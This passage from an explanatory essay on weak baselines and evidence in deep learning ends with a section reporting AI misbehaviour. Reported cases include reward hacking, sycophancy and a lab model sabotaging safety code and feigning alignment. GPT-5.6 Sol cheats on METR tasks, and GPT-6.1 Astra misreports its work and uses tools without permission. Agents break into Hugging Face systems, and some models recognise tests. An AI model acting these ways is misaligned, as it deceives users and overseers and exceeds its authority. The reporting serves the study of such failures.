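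Most of these metric learning papers used no validation set. They measured accuracy on the test images at intervals during training and reported the highest value. A widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50, but the methods it claimed to beat had used an older network, GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 could already find a matching bird for 48.7% of the pictures in a standard collection, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. A 2019 paper does not mention that part of its network was kept fixed during training, which was worth 2 points according to the paper's computer code.

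The baselines were also weak. Some of the low scores for the 2006 methods seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only N/2 pairs from each batch of N images. A batch of 32 images contains 496 pairs, so this code would train on only 16, or about 3%. It also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores, with few attempts to run the old methods properly.

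Musgrave and colleagues gave each of 14 methods the same network, the same image processing and 50 rounds of automatic tuning. They tuned on half of the image classes and tested on the other half. They then trained the best version of each method ten times and averaged the results. The table shows, for some of the methods, the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

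| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric learning | | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

On birds, the contrastive loss beat every later method. On cars and products, the best new methods beat it by 3.7 and 3.1 points, more than chance would explain, but these are relative gains of less than 5%. The newer methods were therefore oversold, though all of them did far better than a network without metric learning. FastAP's score may be too low, because it caught up with the others on birds when Musgrave and colleagues used larger batches.

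The results also count against some of the theory. The contrastive loss applies the same distance limits to every pair of images, even though some pairs are naturally more alike than others. The triplet loss was supposed to correct this weakness, but it did worse on all three collections. Musgrave and colleagues conclude more generally that if a method brings no gain, any explanation of the gain must also be wrong.

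One popular measure in the field was faulty too. Normalized mutual information, which measures how well a computer's groupings of the images match the true classes, tends to be high when there are many classes. Networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored between 73 and 81 out of 100 on the products, which have about 20,000 classes, but only between 18 and 24 on the birds, which have about 200.

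The field relied on misleadingly low baseline scores for about four years. Any researcher could have exposed the problem by rerunning the 2006 methods with good settings, but copying the scores was easier and made new methods look better.

### Changes to the Transformer

Just over three years after the Transformer was introduced, Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google tested more than 40 proposed changes to it in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They started from a standard version with 223 million weights and trained the modified versions on the same web text. They then trained each version further to answer questions, summarize articles and solve a set of language-understanding problems called SuperGLUE. In a separate test, they trained the networks to translate English into German.

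With a few exceptions, each version had about the same number of weights as the standard one or used about the same amount of computation. The settings stayed the same for nearly all of them. To measure luck, Narang and colleagues also trained each version five times for an eighth of the full length. Here are some of the results (a lower prediction error is better):

| Version | Weights | Prediction error | SuperGLUE | Translation |
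|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 223 million | 1.838 | 71.7 | 26.6 |
| SwiGLU | 223 million | 1.789 | 76.0 | 27.0 |
| GELU | 223 million | 1.838 | 75.8 | 26.5 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 million | 1.758 | 75.4 | 26.8 |
| Transparent attention | 223 million | 1.874 | 54.3 | 26.8 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 million | 2.053 | 70.1 | 23.9 |

Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement, and some did harm. SwiGLU, the component whose success Shazeer credited to divine benevolence, was one of the few that helped. Its average error in the five short runs was 2.127, compared with 2.182 for the standard version. Runs of the same version differed by only a few thousandths, so the gain in prediction was real.

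The 4-point gain on SuperGLUE is less certain. GELU predicted text no better than the standard version but scored nearly as well as SwiGLU on SuperGLUE, so the standard version may have scored low by chance. Shazeer also worked on this project, so it was not a fully independent test of his idea.

Most of the changes that helped were small, such as a different function inside a layer, or they added weights or made the network slower. Others had been developed in the same software that Narang and colleagues used, which suggests that a method may depend on details of its original program and fail when somebody else rebuilds it.

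An inventor could object that Narang and colleagues rebuilt the method badly. To check, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the new versions were correct. This is reassuring, but the other six versions remain unconfirmed. Inventors could also object that the fixed settings favoured the standard Transformer. Narang and colleagues answered that a useful change should work without special settings, and that if settings were the problem, a few more methods should have happened to work well with the ones used.

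Narang and colleagues also tried to improve one method, the Universal Transformer, by tuning it. This model, published in 2018, applies the same layer repeatedly, and its inventors had reported that it beat the standard version. Under the shared settings, its error after the short training period was 2.40. Narang's group tried 25 other configurations, and only two did better. The best reached 2.265, still well above the standard version's 2.182. Poor settings explain part of the gap for this method, but probably not all of it.

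Transparent attention, which adds extra connections between layers, shows the danger of judging a method by a stand-in measure such as prediction error. Its prediction error was only 2% higher than the standard version's, and it translated slightly better, but it scored 17 points lower on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

Five years later, a team at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the exercise with newer methods and larger networks. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 changes, most proposed after 2020, in a model with 1.2 billion weights. They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with the same settings, then tested it on 12 benchmarks.

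Three training runs of the unmodified model gave average scores of 48.15%, 48.20% and 48.53%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Judged against this variation, six of the 19 changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. But with 19 changes to test, luck alone would probably make at least one seem to help or hurt. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained, of 0.9 and 0.7 points, along with five changes that made the model worse.

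The two methods that survived were Softpick, which makes the model completely ignore the less relevant words in a passage, and HybridNorm, which rescales the values inside the network in a new way. When Zhao and colleagues moved to a model with 3 billion weights, HybridNorm failed in all three attempts. Each time, the numbers inside the network grew out of control and training broke down. This would waste an engineer's computing budget, but the failure would be obvious.

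HybridNorm's result at the smaller size was also less secure than it looked, because it came from a single run and three baseline runs give only a rough idea of how much scores vary. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in nine under a test that allows for both problems, even before correcting for the number of changes tested. The case for Softpick is stronger, since each of its three runs beat every baseline run.

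The paper's title may be too pessimistic, however. Zhao and colleagues also trained seven promising changes at the larger size, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They ran that baseline only once, so bad luck could have lowered its score and made all seven look better. But that would take a very unlucky run if scores vary as little at this size as they did in the smaller model. A change that failed the strict test at the smaller size may still help a little, just as a medical trial can miss a modest benefit.

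Some of the failures may also reflect unfair tests. HyperConnections lost 2 points in the smaller model and broke down in the larger one, although its inventors had reported good results in a far bigger network. Zhao and colleagues had to leave out part of the design because their software did not support it. They also trained on passages of only 1,024 tokens, although sigmoid attention's inventors had argued that it might help with long texts.

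Sigmoid attention replaces the step in which a Transformer divides its attention among the words of a passage. In a 2026 test, two years after its publication, it raised the prediction error by only 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points. AttnRes appeared in March 2026, and in May Zhao and colleagues reported a loss of 6 points with a variant of it. The method's inventors had used a different kind of model, so it may still be useful there.

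This time the baseline included SwiGLU. One alternative, which squares ReLU's output, scored half a point higher, but the difference was not significant after the correction. SwiGLU did improve on plain ReLU, but simpler functions may work equally well.

### Faster training

Most of the cost of building a language model goes into its first, longest stage of training, so a learning rule, or optimizer, that got the same result sooner would save a lot of money. The usual optimizer is AdamW. Since about 2023, many papers have proposed alternatives that supposedly train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

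In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned every optimizer, including AdamW, by changing one setting at a time until no change helped. A full search on the largest model would have taken too much compute, so they predicted its settings from the results for smaller models. When they checked the prediction for AdamW, the predicted settings performed almost as well as those from a full search.

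None of the rivals achieved a speed-up greater than 1.4 over AdamW, which means that AdamW would need at most 1.4 times as much text to reach the same prediction error.

| Optimizer | Speed-up claimed | Speed-up that Wen and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | About 1.3 in small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights |
| Soap | 1.4 | About 1.3 in small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights |
| Mars | 2 | Below 1.2 on average |
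| Cautious AdamW | 2 | Below 1.2 on average |
| Sophia | 2 | No significant gain in models below 0.5 billion weights |

Many of the inflated claims arose because researchers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. That recipe's learning rate is much too low for a small model, and Wen and colleagues found that correcting it alone could make AdamW twice as fast. A new optimizer with a well-chosen learning rate could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW without being any better. The Soap paper tuned its baseline separately, and its claim was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues found.

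A comparison of optimizers can be unfair even when they all use the same settings. Weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for a similar optimizer called Lion, so any shared value will handicap at least one of them. Both teams that tested Transformer changes deliberately kept the settings fixed, which shows whether a change helps an engineer who adds it to an existing system and alters nothing else. Tuning each method separately shows how well it can do at its best.

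A researcher who compares two optimizers halfway through training may also pick the wrong one, because engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and one optimizer can overtake the other during this phase. The steroid trial similarly recorded outcomes at discharge and missed what happened to patients later.

An unnoticed detail can spoil even a careful comparison. The original experiments comparing the optimizers Sophia and AdamW tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but the code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made a low learning rate look best for AdamW. With properly shuffled text, AdamW could use a much higher rate, and Sophia's advantage disappeared.

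The remaining gain may matter little in practice. At 1.2 billion weights and with the largest amount of training text, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for AdamW. Muon also needs more computation per step, up to about 10% more when implemented well, which could cancel most of a 1.1-fold saving in text. Wen and colleagues predict from the trend in their results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. But they trained no model larger than 1.2 billion weights, and the builders of the Kimi K2 language model chose a variant of Muon, so it is still unclear which optimizer is better for large models.

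Another careful study from the same year, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked the optimizers differently, with Mars ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that Semenov's team trained its small models on far less text per step, which favours optimizers that smooth out random variation. If so, each ranking could be right for its own conditions, and an engineer would need to know which study better resembles the planned training run.

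The benefits of the new optimizers were exaggerated, though several are useful for small models. The weak baseline stayed in use for about five years, from the GPT-3 recipe to the papers of 2025, even though Schmidt and colleagues had compared an earlier generation of optimizers in 2021 and concluded that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speed-ups. Apart from Kimi K2, large models were still mostly trained with AdamW, so the exaggeration did more damage to the research literature than to the models people use.

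### Batch normalization and Adam

A method can also remain useful after its explanation fails. Batch normalization, which two researchers at Google introduced in 2015, rescales the values inside a network during training so that they have a standard average and spread across each batch of examples. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", or changes in a layer's inputs while earlier layers are still learning.

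Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the original batch normalization paper never said how to measure internal covariate shift, which made its explanation of the method hard to test. Other researchers repeated the explanation anyway, and one paper called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks very hard to train. By 2018, three years after the method appeared, new work suggested that the explanation was wrong. Rosar Kos Lassance (2020), in *Graphs for deep learning representations*, cites several researchers who rejected it, but notes that many architectures still depended on batch normalization.

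Musgrave and colleagues were not testing batch normalization, but their results are better evidence that it helps than its wide use is. Before any metric learning, a version of GoogleNet with batch normalization scored higher than the original by 10 points on birds, 13 on cars and 5.5 on products. The two networks also differ in other ways, so batch normalization may not explain the whole gap.

Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, has a similar history. Its inventors supported it with a proof that it would reach a good solution for a simple class of problems, but other researchers later found that the proof was incorrect. Those problems were much simpler than training a neural network, so even a correct proof would have given little reason to expect Adam to train one well. The better evidence for AdamW is how well it did against newer optimizers once Wen and colleagues had tuned it properly.

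## Harms that a deep learning success measure misses

Even a fair comparison shows only whether a training method raises the score that engineers chose. A method can raise that score while causing harm that nobody is measuring, much as the heart drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats but raised the death rate.

This often happens in *reinforcement learning*, where a network acts, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early example in December 2016. Researchers trained a network on a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The network found a spot where it could circle and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average and never finished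 the race.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Anyone watching the boat could see that something was wrong, but nobody can read more than a tiny part of what a chatbot says to millions of people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

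OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

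A simplified example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user rating

where w is the weight given to users' ratings. A frank answer has a main score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.6. A flattering answer has a main score of 0.6 and a user rating of 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings (w) | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
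|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once the weight w exceeds 0.4. If two changes each add 0.25 to w, an engineer who tests them separately will see the frank answer score higher both times. With both changes in place, training will favour flattery.

Before launch, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for launch measured it.

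Expert testers also talk with each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

An A/B test normally assigns users at random, as a good medical trial does, but OpenAI's test measured only signs of approval. If users prefer flattery, a larger test would only have made the company more certain that users liked the update.

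The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

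Three days is much shorter than the decades doctors took to connect teething powders with pink disease. Users could recognize flattery within one conversation and complain about it. A harm that built up over months, such as growing dependence on a chatbot for personal advice, might not have shown up in a weekend of monitoring.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems such as deception, invented facts or a bad personality block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some models early.

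The testers were right this time, but OpenAI does not say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how much their unease should count. OpenAI also does not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, so its explanation of the cause is plausible but untested.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

Developers train models to write programs by rewarding code that passes automatic checks. Models sometimes pass the checks without solving the problem. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported from an experiment that learning to cheat in this way could make a model behave badly in other situations (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*).

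The researchers began with a model that had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They gave it information about ways of cheating, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed cheating. As expected, the model learned to cheat. The researchers then tested it for *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that goes against what its developers or users intend, in situations unrelated to passing coding checks.

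When researchers asked a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. Misbehaviour rose sharply on all the tests when the model learned to cheat, but an engineer who looked only at the coding reward would have seen the model improving.

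MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations | The model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks by itself |
| Safety training on a wider range of situations | Reduced the misalignment |
| Preventing the cheating | Prevented the wider misalignment |
| Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable | Reduced misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time |

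Ordinary safety training mostly hid the problem. A company that tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked, because the tests covered the same kind of situation as the training. Similarly, an engineer who fixes only the mistakes that show up on a benchmark will see the score rise without learning whether the system makes other mistakes.

The last remedy, which the researchers call *inoculation prompting*, also helps to explain the result. The model cheated almost all the time with or without the instruction permitting it, so cheating alone could not account for all the sabotage. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. If so, rewarding forbidden cheating would strengthen the other bad conduct too, while permitting the cheating would break the association. Anthropic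 has begun to use inoculation prompting in training Claude, but the method does not stop the cheating, so users would still receive code that does not work.

The researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks on which cheating would succeed, so the rates are not estimates for the models that Anthropic sells. They also found the harm quickly because they were looking for it. The study does not show how long a company would take to notice if it watched only the coding score.

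### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. They can first filter the text to remove anything harmful, and a clean result is a sign of success. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) reported that a student could pick up the teacher's traits from text that seemed unrelated to them.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. In one of the original experiments, a model chose the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on numbers from a teacher that favoured owls, and more than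 60% of the time afterwards.

Harmful traits could spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the training data. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of harmless questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Searching the data with language models did not reliably reveal signs of the teacher's traits.

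Some simple mathematics makes this less mysterious. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that acquiring a trait has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any piece of text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table showing how each output responds to a small change in each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights shift by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the shift by d:

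d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. This is true for any text, even meaningless text. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, but it too covers only small steps from a shared starting point. It does not show how strongly a trait will come through in a large model after thousands of steps.

The argument also does not hold if the two networks start with different weights, because the same shift in weights can then have a different effect. Consistent with this, traits generally did not pass between models from different families in the experiments, so a developer could lower the risk by choosing an unrelated teacher. That may be inconvenient for a company that wants to train its next model on text from its previous one.

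The effect may depend on how developers retrain the student. LoRA reduces the compute needed for retraining by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to this method. The paper notes that researchers have found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, and smaller Qwen and Gemma models. But OpenAI does not disclose how its retraining service works, so outsiders cannot check whether LoRA explains the results for the GPT models.

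LoRA cannot explain everything in the original work, because one of the experiments did not use it. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a teacher's outputs on images of random noise, using only outputs unrelated to recognizing digits. The student still learned to recognize more than half of a set of handwritten digits. The basic effect is therefore real, but it may be weak in large language models trained without LoRA. These were all laboratory experiments, and they do not show that a harmful trait has spread between commercial models in this way.

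### One model with three scores

Reward hacking can distort tests of a finished model as well as its training. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. It is not how long the model itself works.

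In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. The time horizon therefore depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
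| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester leaves out the four tasks it cheated on, the model has solved three of six, or 50%. Depending on how the tester counts cheating, tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon, within it or exactly at it, even though the model's behavior is the same.

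Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating creates the same problem as patients dropping out of a study. Cheating was more common on some tasks than others, and without those attempts METR had no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting cheating as failure also has a drawback, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Errors in a benchmark's questions can also spoil a score, but here a tester with perfect questions could still have been unable to say how capable the model was. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

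METR found the problem because it examined how the model reached its answers. Someone who saw only which tasks the model passed could have reported the largest figure in good faith. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Separate checks can catch harms that a capability score misses. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but it did worse than the previous version on alignment tests.

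Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was not always honest about what it had or had not done. She said it also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. According to Jain, OpenAI had to balance staying within a task's limits against "laziness", or giving up when the work became difficult. An agent that never stops to ask will probably finish more tasks, so the same habit could both raise the capability score and cause the harm.

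Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* gives no rates for either problem, so outsiders cannot judge how much worse the model was. Still, OpenAI shelved a more capable product shortly before its annual developer conference, where it had often announced new products. In April 2025, it had launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

OpenAI had built one of its tests for this kind of behaviour only after hundreds of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while working on a cybersecurity test during the summer. The new test measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorized to do. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. A result of zero in 100 attempts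 would still be consistent with a true rate of about 3%. GPT-6.1 Astra's problems with authorization also show that a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

A check also helps only if someone acts on the result. OpenAI stated in its safety report on GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended during coding tasks, but released it anyway. And a check before release cannot prevent harm during development. According to Mint, many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release.

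OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The company's safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar problem, but this comparison is with GPT-6, so it does not show whether GPT-6.2 was more honest than GPT-6.1.

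Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested leading models for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large are unlikely to be luck, and a buyer could not have learned about them from a capability score.

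The low rate is harder to interpret because OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Suppose a model that behaves well everywhere passes 99% of such tests, and a model that behaves well mainly when it recognizes a test passes 95%. The first model is then only 0.99/0.95 = 1.04 times as likely to pass a test, so a pass is weak evidence that a model behaves well everywhere. METR raised this difficulty in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, and said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less.

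## How far the medical comparison applies to deep learning

AI developers have a harder job than doctors had in one respect, because a language model that recognizes a test may act differently during it, while pneumonia runs the same course whether or not a doctor is counting the deaths. In most other respects their job is easier. Deep learning researchers can often repeat an experiment the same day, so anyone who compares their field with bloodletting has to explain how a useless method could last in it.

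### Experiments that others can rerun

Hartshorne and Osler had different counts of pneumonia deaths from the same Philadelphia hospital, and neither could easily show that the other was wrong. The statistician Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that machine learning has largely escaped this problem. He credits its rapid progress to researchers sharing their data, sharing code that others can run, and competing in public challenges with a fixed dataset and scoring rule. A researcher can be running another team's experiment "within minutes or even seconds of hearing about it", then change one part and run it again.

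Donoho remembers when researchers had to reconstruct each other's work from articles that left out steps. They often failed, so they learned to distrust results from elsewhere. Clinical research still tends to lack shared data, because patients' records are private.

Rerunning an experiment exposes only some errors, however, because a mistake in the code will produce the same wrong number again. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* examined four studies, published in leading political science journals, that used machine learning to predict civil wars. The studies seemed to show that the new methods beat logistic regression, a much older statistical technique. But information about the test cases had leaked into the training data, for instance when researchers filled in missing values for both sets together. After correction, the new methods were not substantially better in any of the four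 studies. In one comparison, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.015 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The same ease of sharing also helps a method spread before anyone has tested it well. Donoho describes a program called Seurat, which biologists use to analyse the activity of genes in single cells. His collaborator at first asked whether they could trust it, but after going to a conference told him "you now have no choice", because nobody would take their work seriously without it. Donoho looked at several competing programs and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was easy to use and produced attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations". Seurat may be excellent, but its popularity is weak evidence of that. Tanaka and colleagues similarly assumed, in their model of folk remedies, that people copy what they see others using.

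### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

For about ten years, researchers compared image recognition systems on the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and often tuned their systems on the test images. Much of the apparent progress could therefore have come from fitting those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets from the same image sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran dozens of published systems on them. Benjamin Recht had shared the 2017 award with Rahimi, so he was unlikely to be biased in favour of the field's habits.

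Every system did worse on the new images. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | System | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best system | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best system on the original test | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
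| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

A drop of this kind has three possible parts:

old score − new score = effect of fitting the old test images + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance was too small to matter much, since the new ImageNet test had 10,000 images and a margin of error of about one percentage point. To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared older systems with newer ones. The newer systems came out of more years of tuning on the same images, so if fitting explained the drop, they should have lost the most. In fact they tended to lose less. On ImageNet, the relation was roughly

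new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A system that scored 70 on the old test would score about 57.5 on the new one, and one that scored 80 would score about 68.6. The 10-point gain becomes about 11 points, so the progress was real.

The most likely cause of the drop is that the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues built a test from only the easiest images they had collected, the systems scored almost as well as they had originally. So a claim that a computer recognizes images better than people do may depend on how researchers chose the test images.

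The systems ranked in nearly the same order on the new ImageNet test as on the original, which is the best evidence that trial and error on a fixed test can work. But this evidence is about whole systems whose scores on ImageNet varied widely, from 21% to 83%. The new test could not have confirmed a gain of half a point. The system that ranked fourth on the original test came first on the new one, and the original winner came third, with a score almost equal to that of the new winner. The result is therefore compatible with the re-tests in which many individual methods lost their advantage.

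Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at a Max Planck institute in Germany, has extended the argument. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) also sets out the critics' case, including the worry that researchers will build systems that exploit quirks in the test data. An article of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes ImageNot, a dataset of untidy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. Its creators trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

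The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says it is unclear how benchmarks give reliable rankings when researchers reuse them so heavily. Trusting benchmarks is thus another case of trusting a practice because it has worked, though researchers have tested this one on fresh data.

The rankings may also be less reliable for chatbots. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test AI systems, accepts much of Hardt's argument but notes that rankings are stable only if all the systems learned from the same data. The ImageNet systems generally did, but companies that build language models choose their own training text and often keep it secret. A model may therefore rank higher on one benchmark than another simply because its training text resembled the first benchmark's questions.

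### Answers that people can check

A network with random weights correctly identifies about one CIFAR-10 image in ten, because the images show ten kinds of object, and it does not improve without training. Engineers therefore don't need a control group to learn that training had an effect. But when they add a component to a system that already works, they may credit the component with what the system would have done anyway, just as a doctor may credit a treatment with a natural recovery.

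People can also check some of a trained network's outputs directly. A bilingual reader can check a translation, and a mathematician can check each step of a proof without knowing how the network found it. A doctor could not tell by examining a recovered patient whether bloodletting had caused the recovery.

But these are unusually favourable cases. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), Kyunghyun Cho complains that the field concentrates too much on problems whose answers are easy to verify. These problems also have the most data, so systems do well on them from the start. If he is right, deep learning built its reputation mainly on tasks where the comparison with medicine is weakest, and people may then trust it on tasks where the answers are hard to check.

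Cappelen and Dever think Rahimi was right to speak of alchemy, and they add their own reason. Developers present their systems as telling us things, but have no theory of what the outputs mean. In one of their examples, a doctor photographs a mole and a program called SkinVision prints "Malignancy chance = 73%". Cappelen and Dever ask what makes that number a statement about cancer. An imaginary engineer in their book replies that the number doesn't need to mean anything, because the doctor can act on it as long as the program is reliable.

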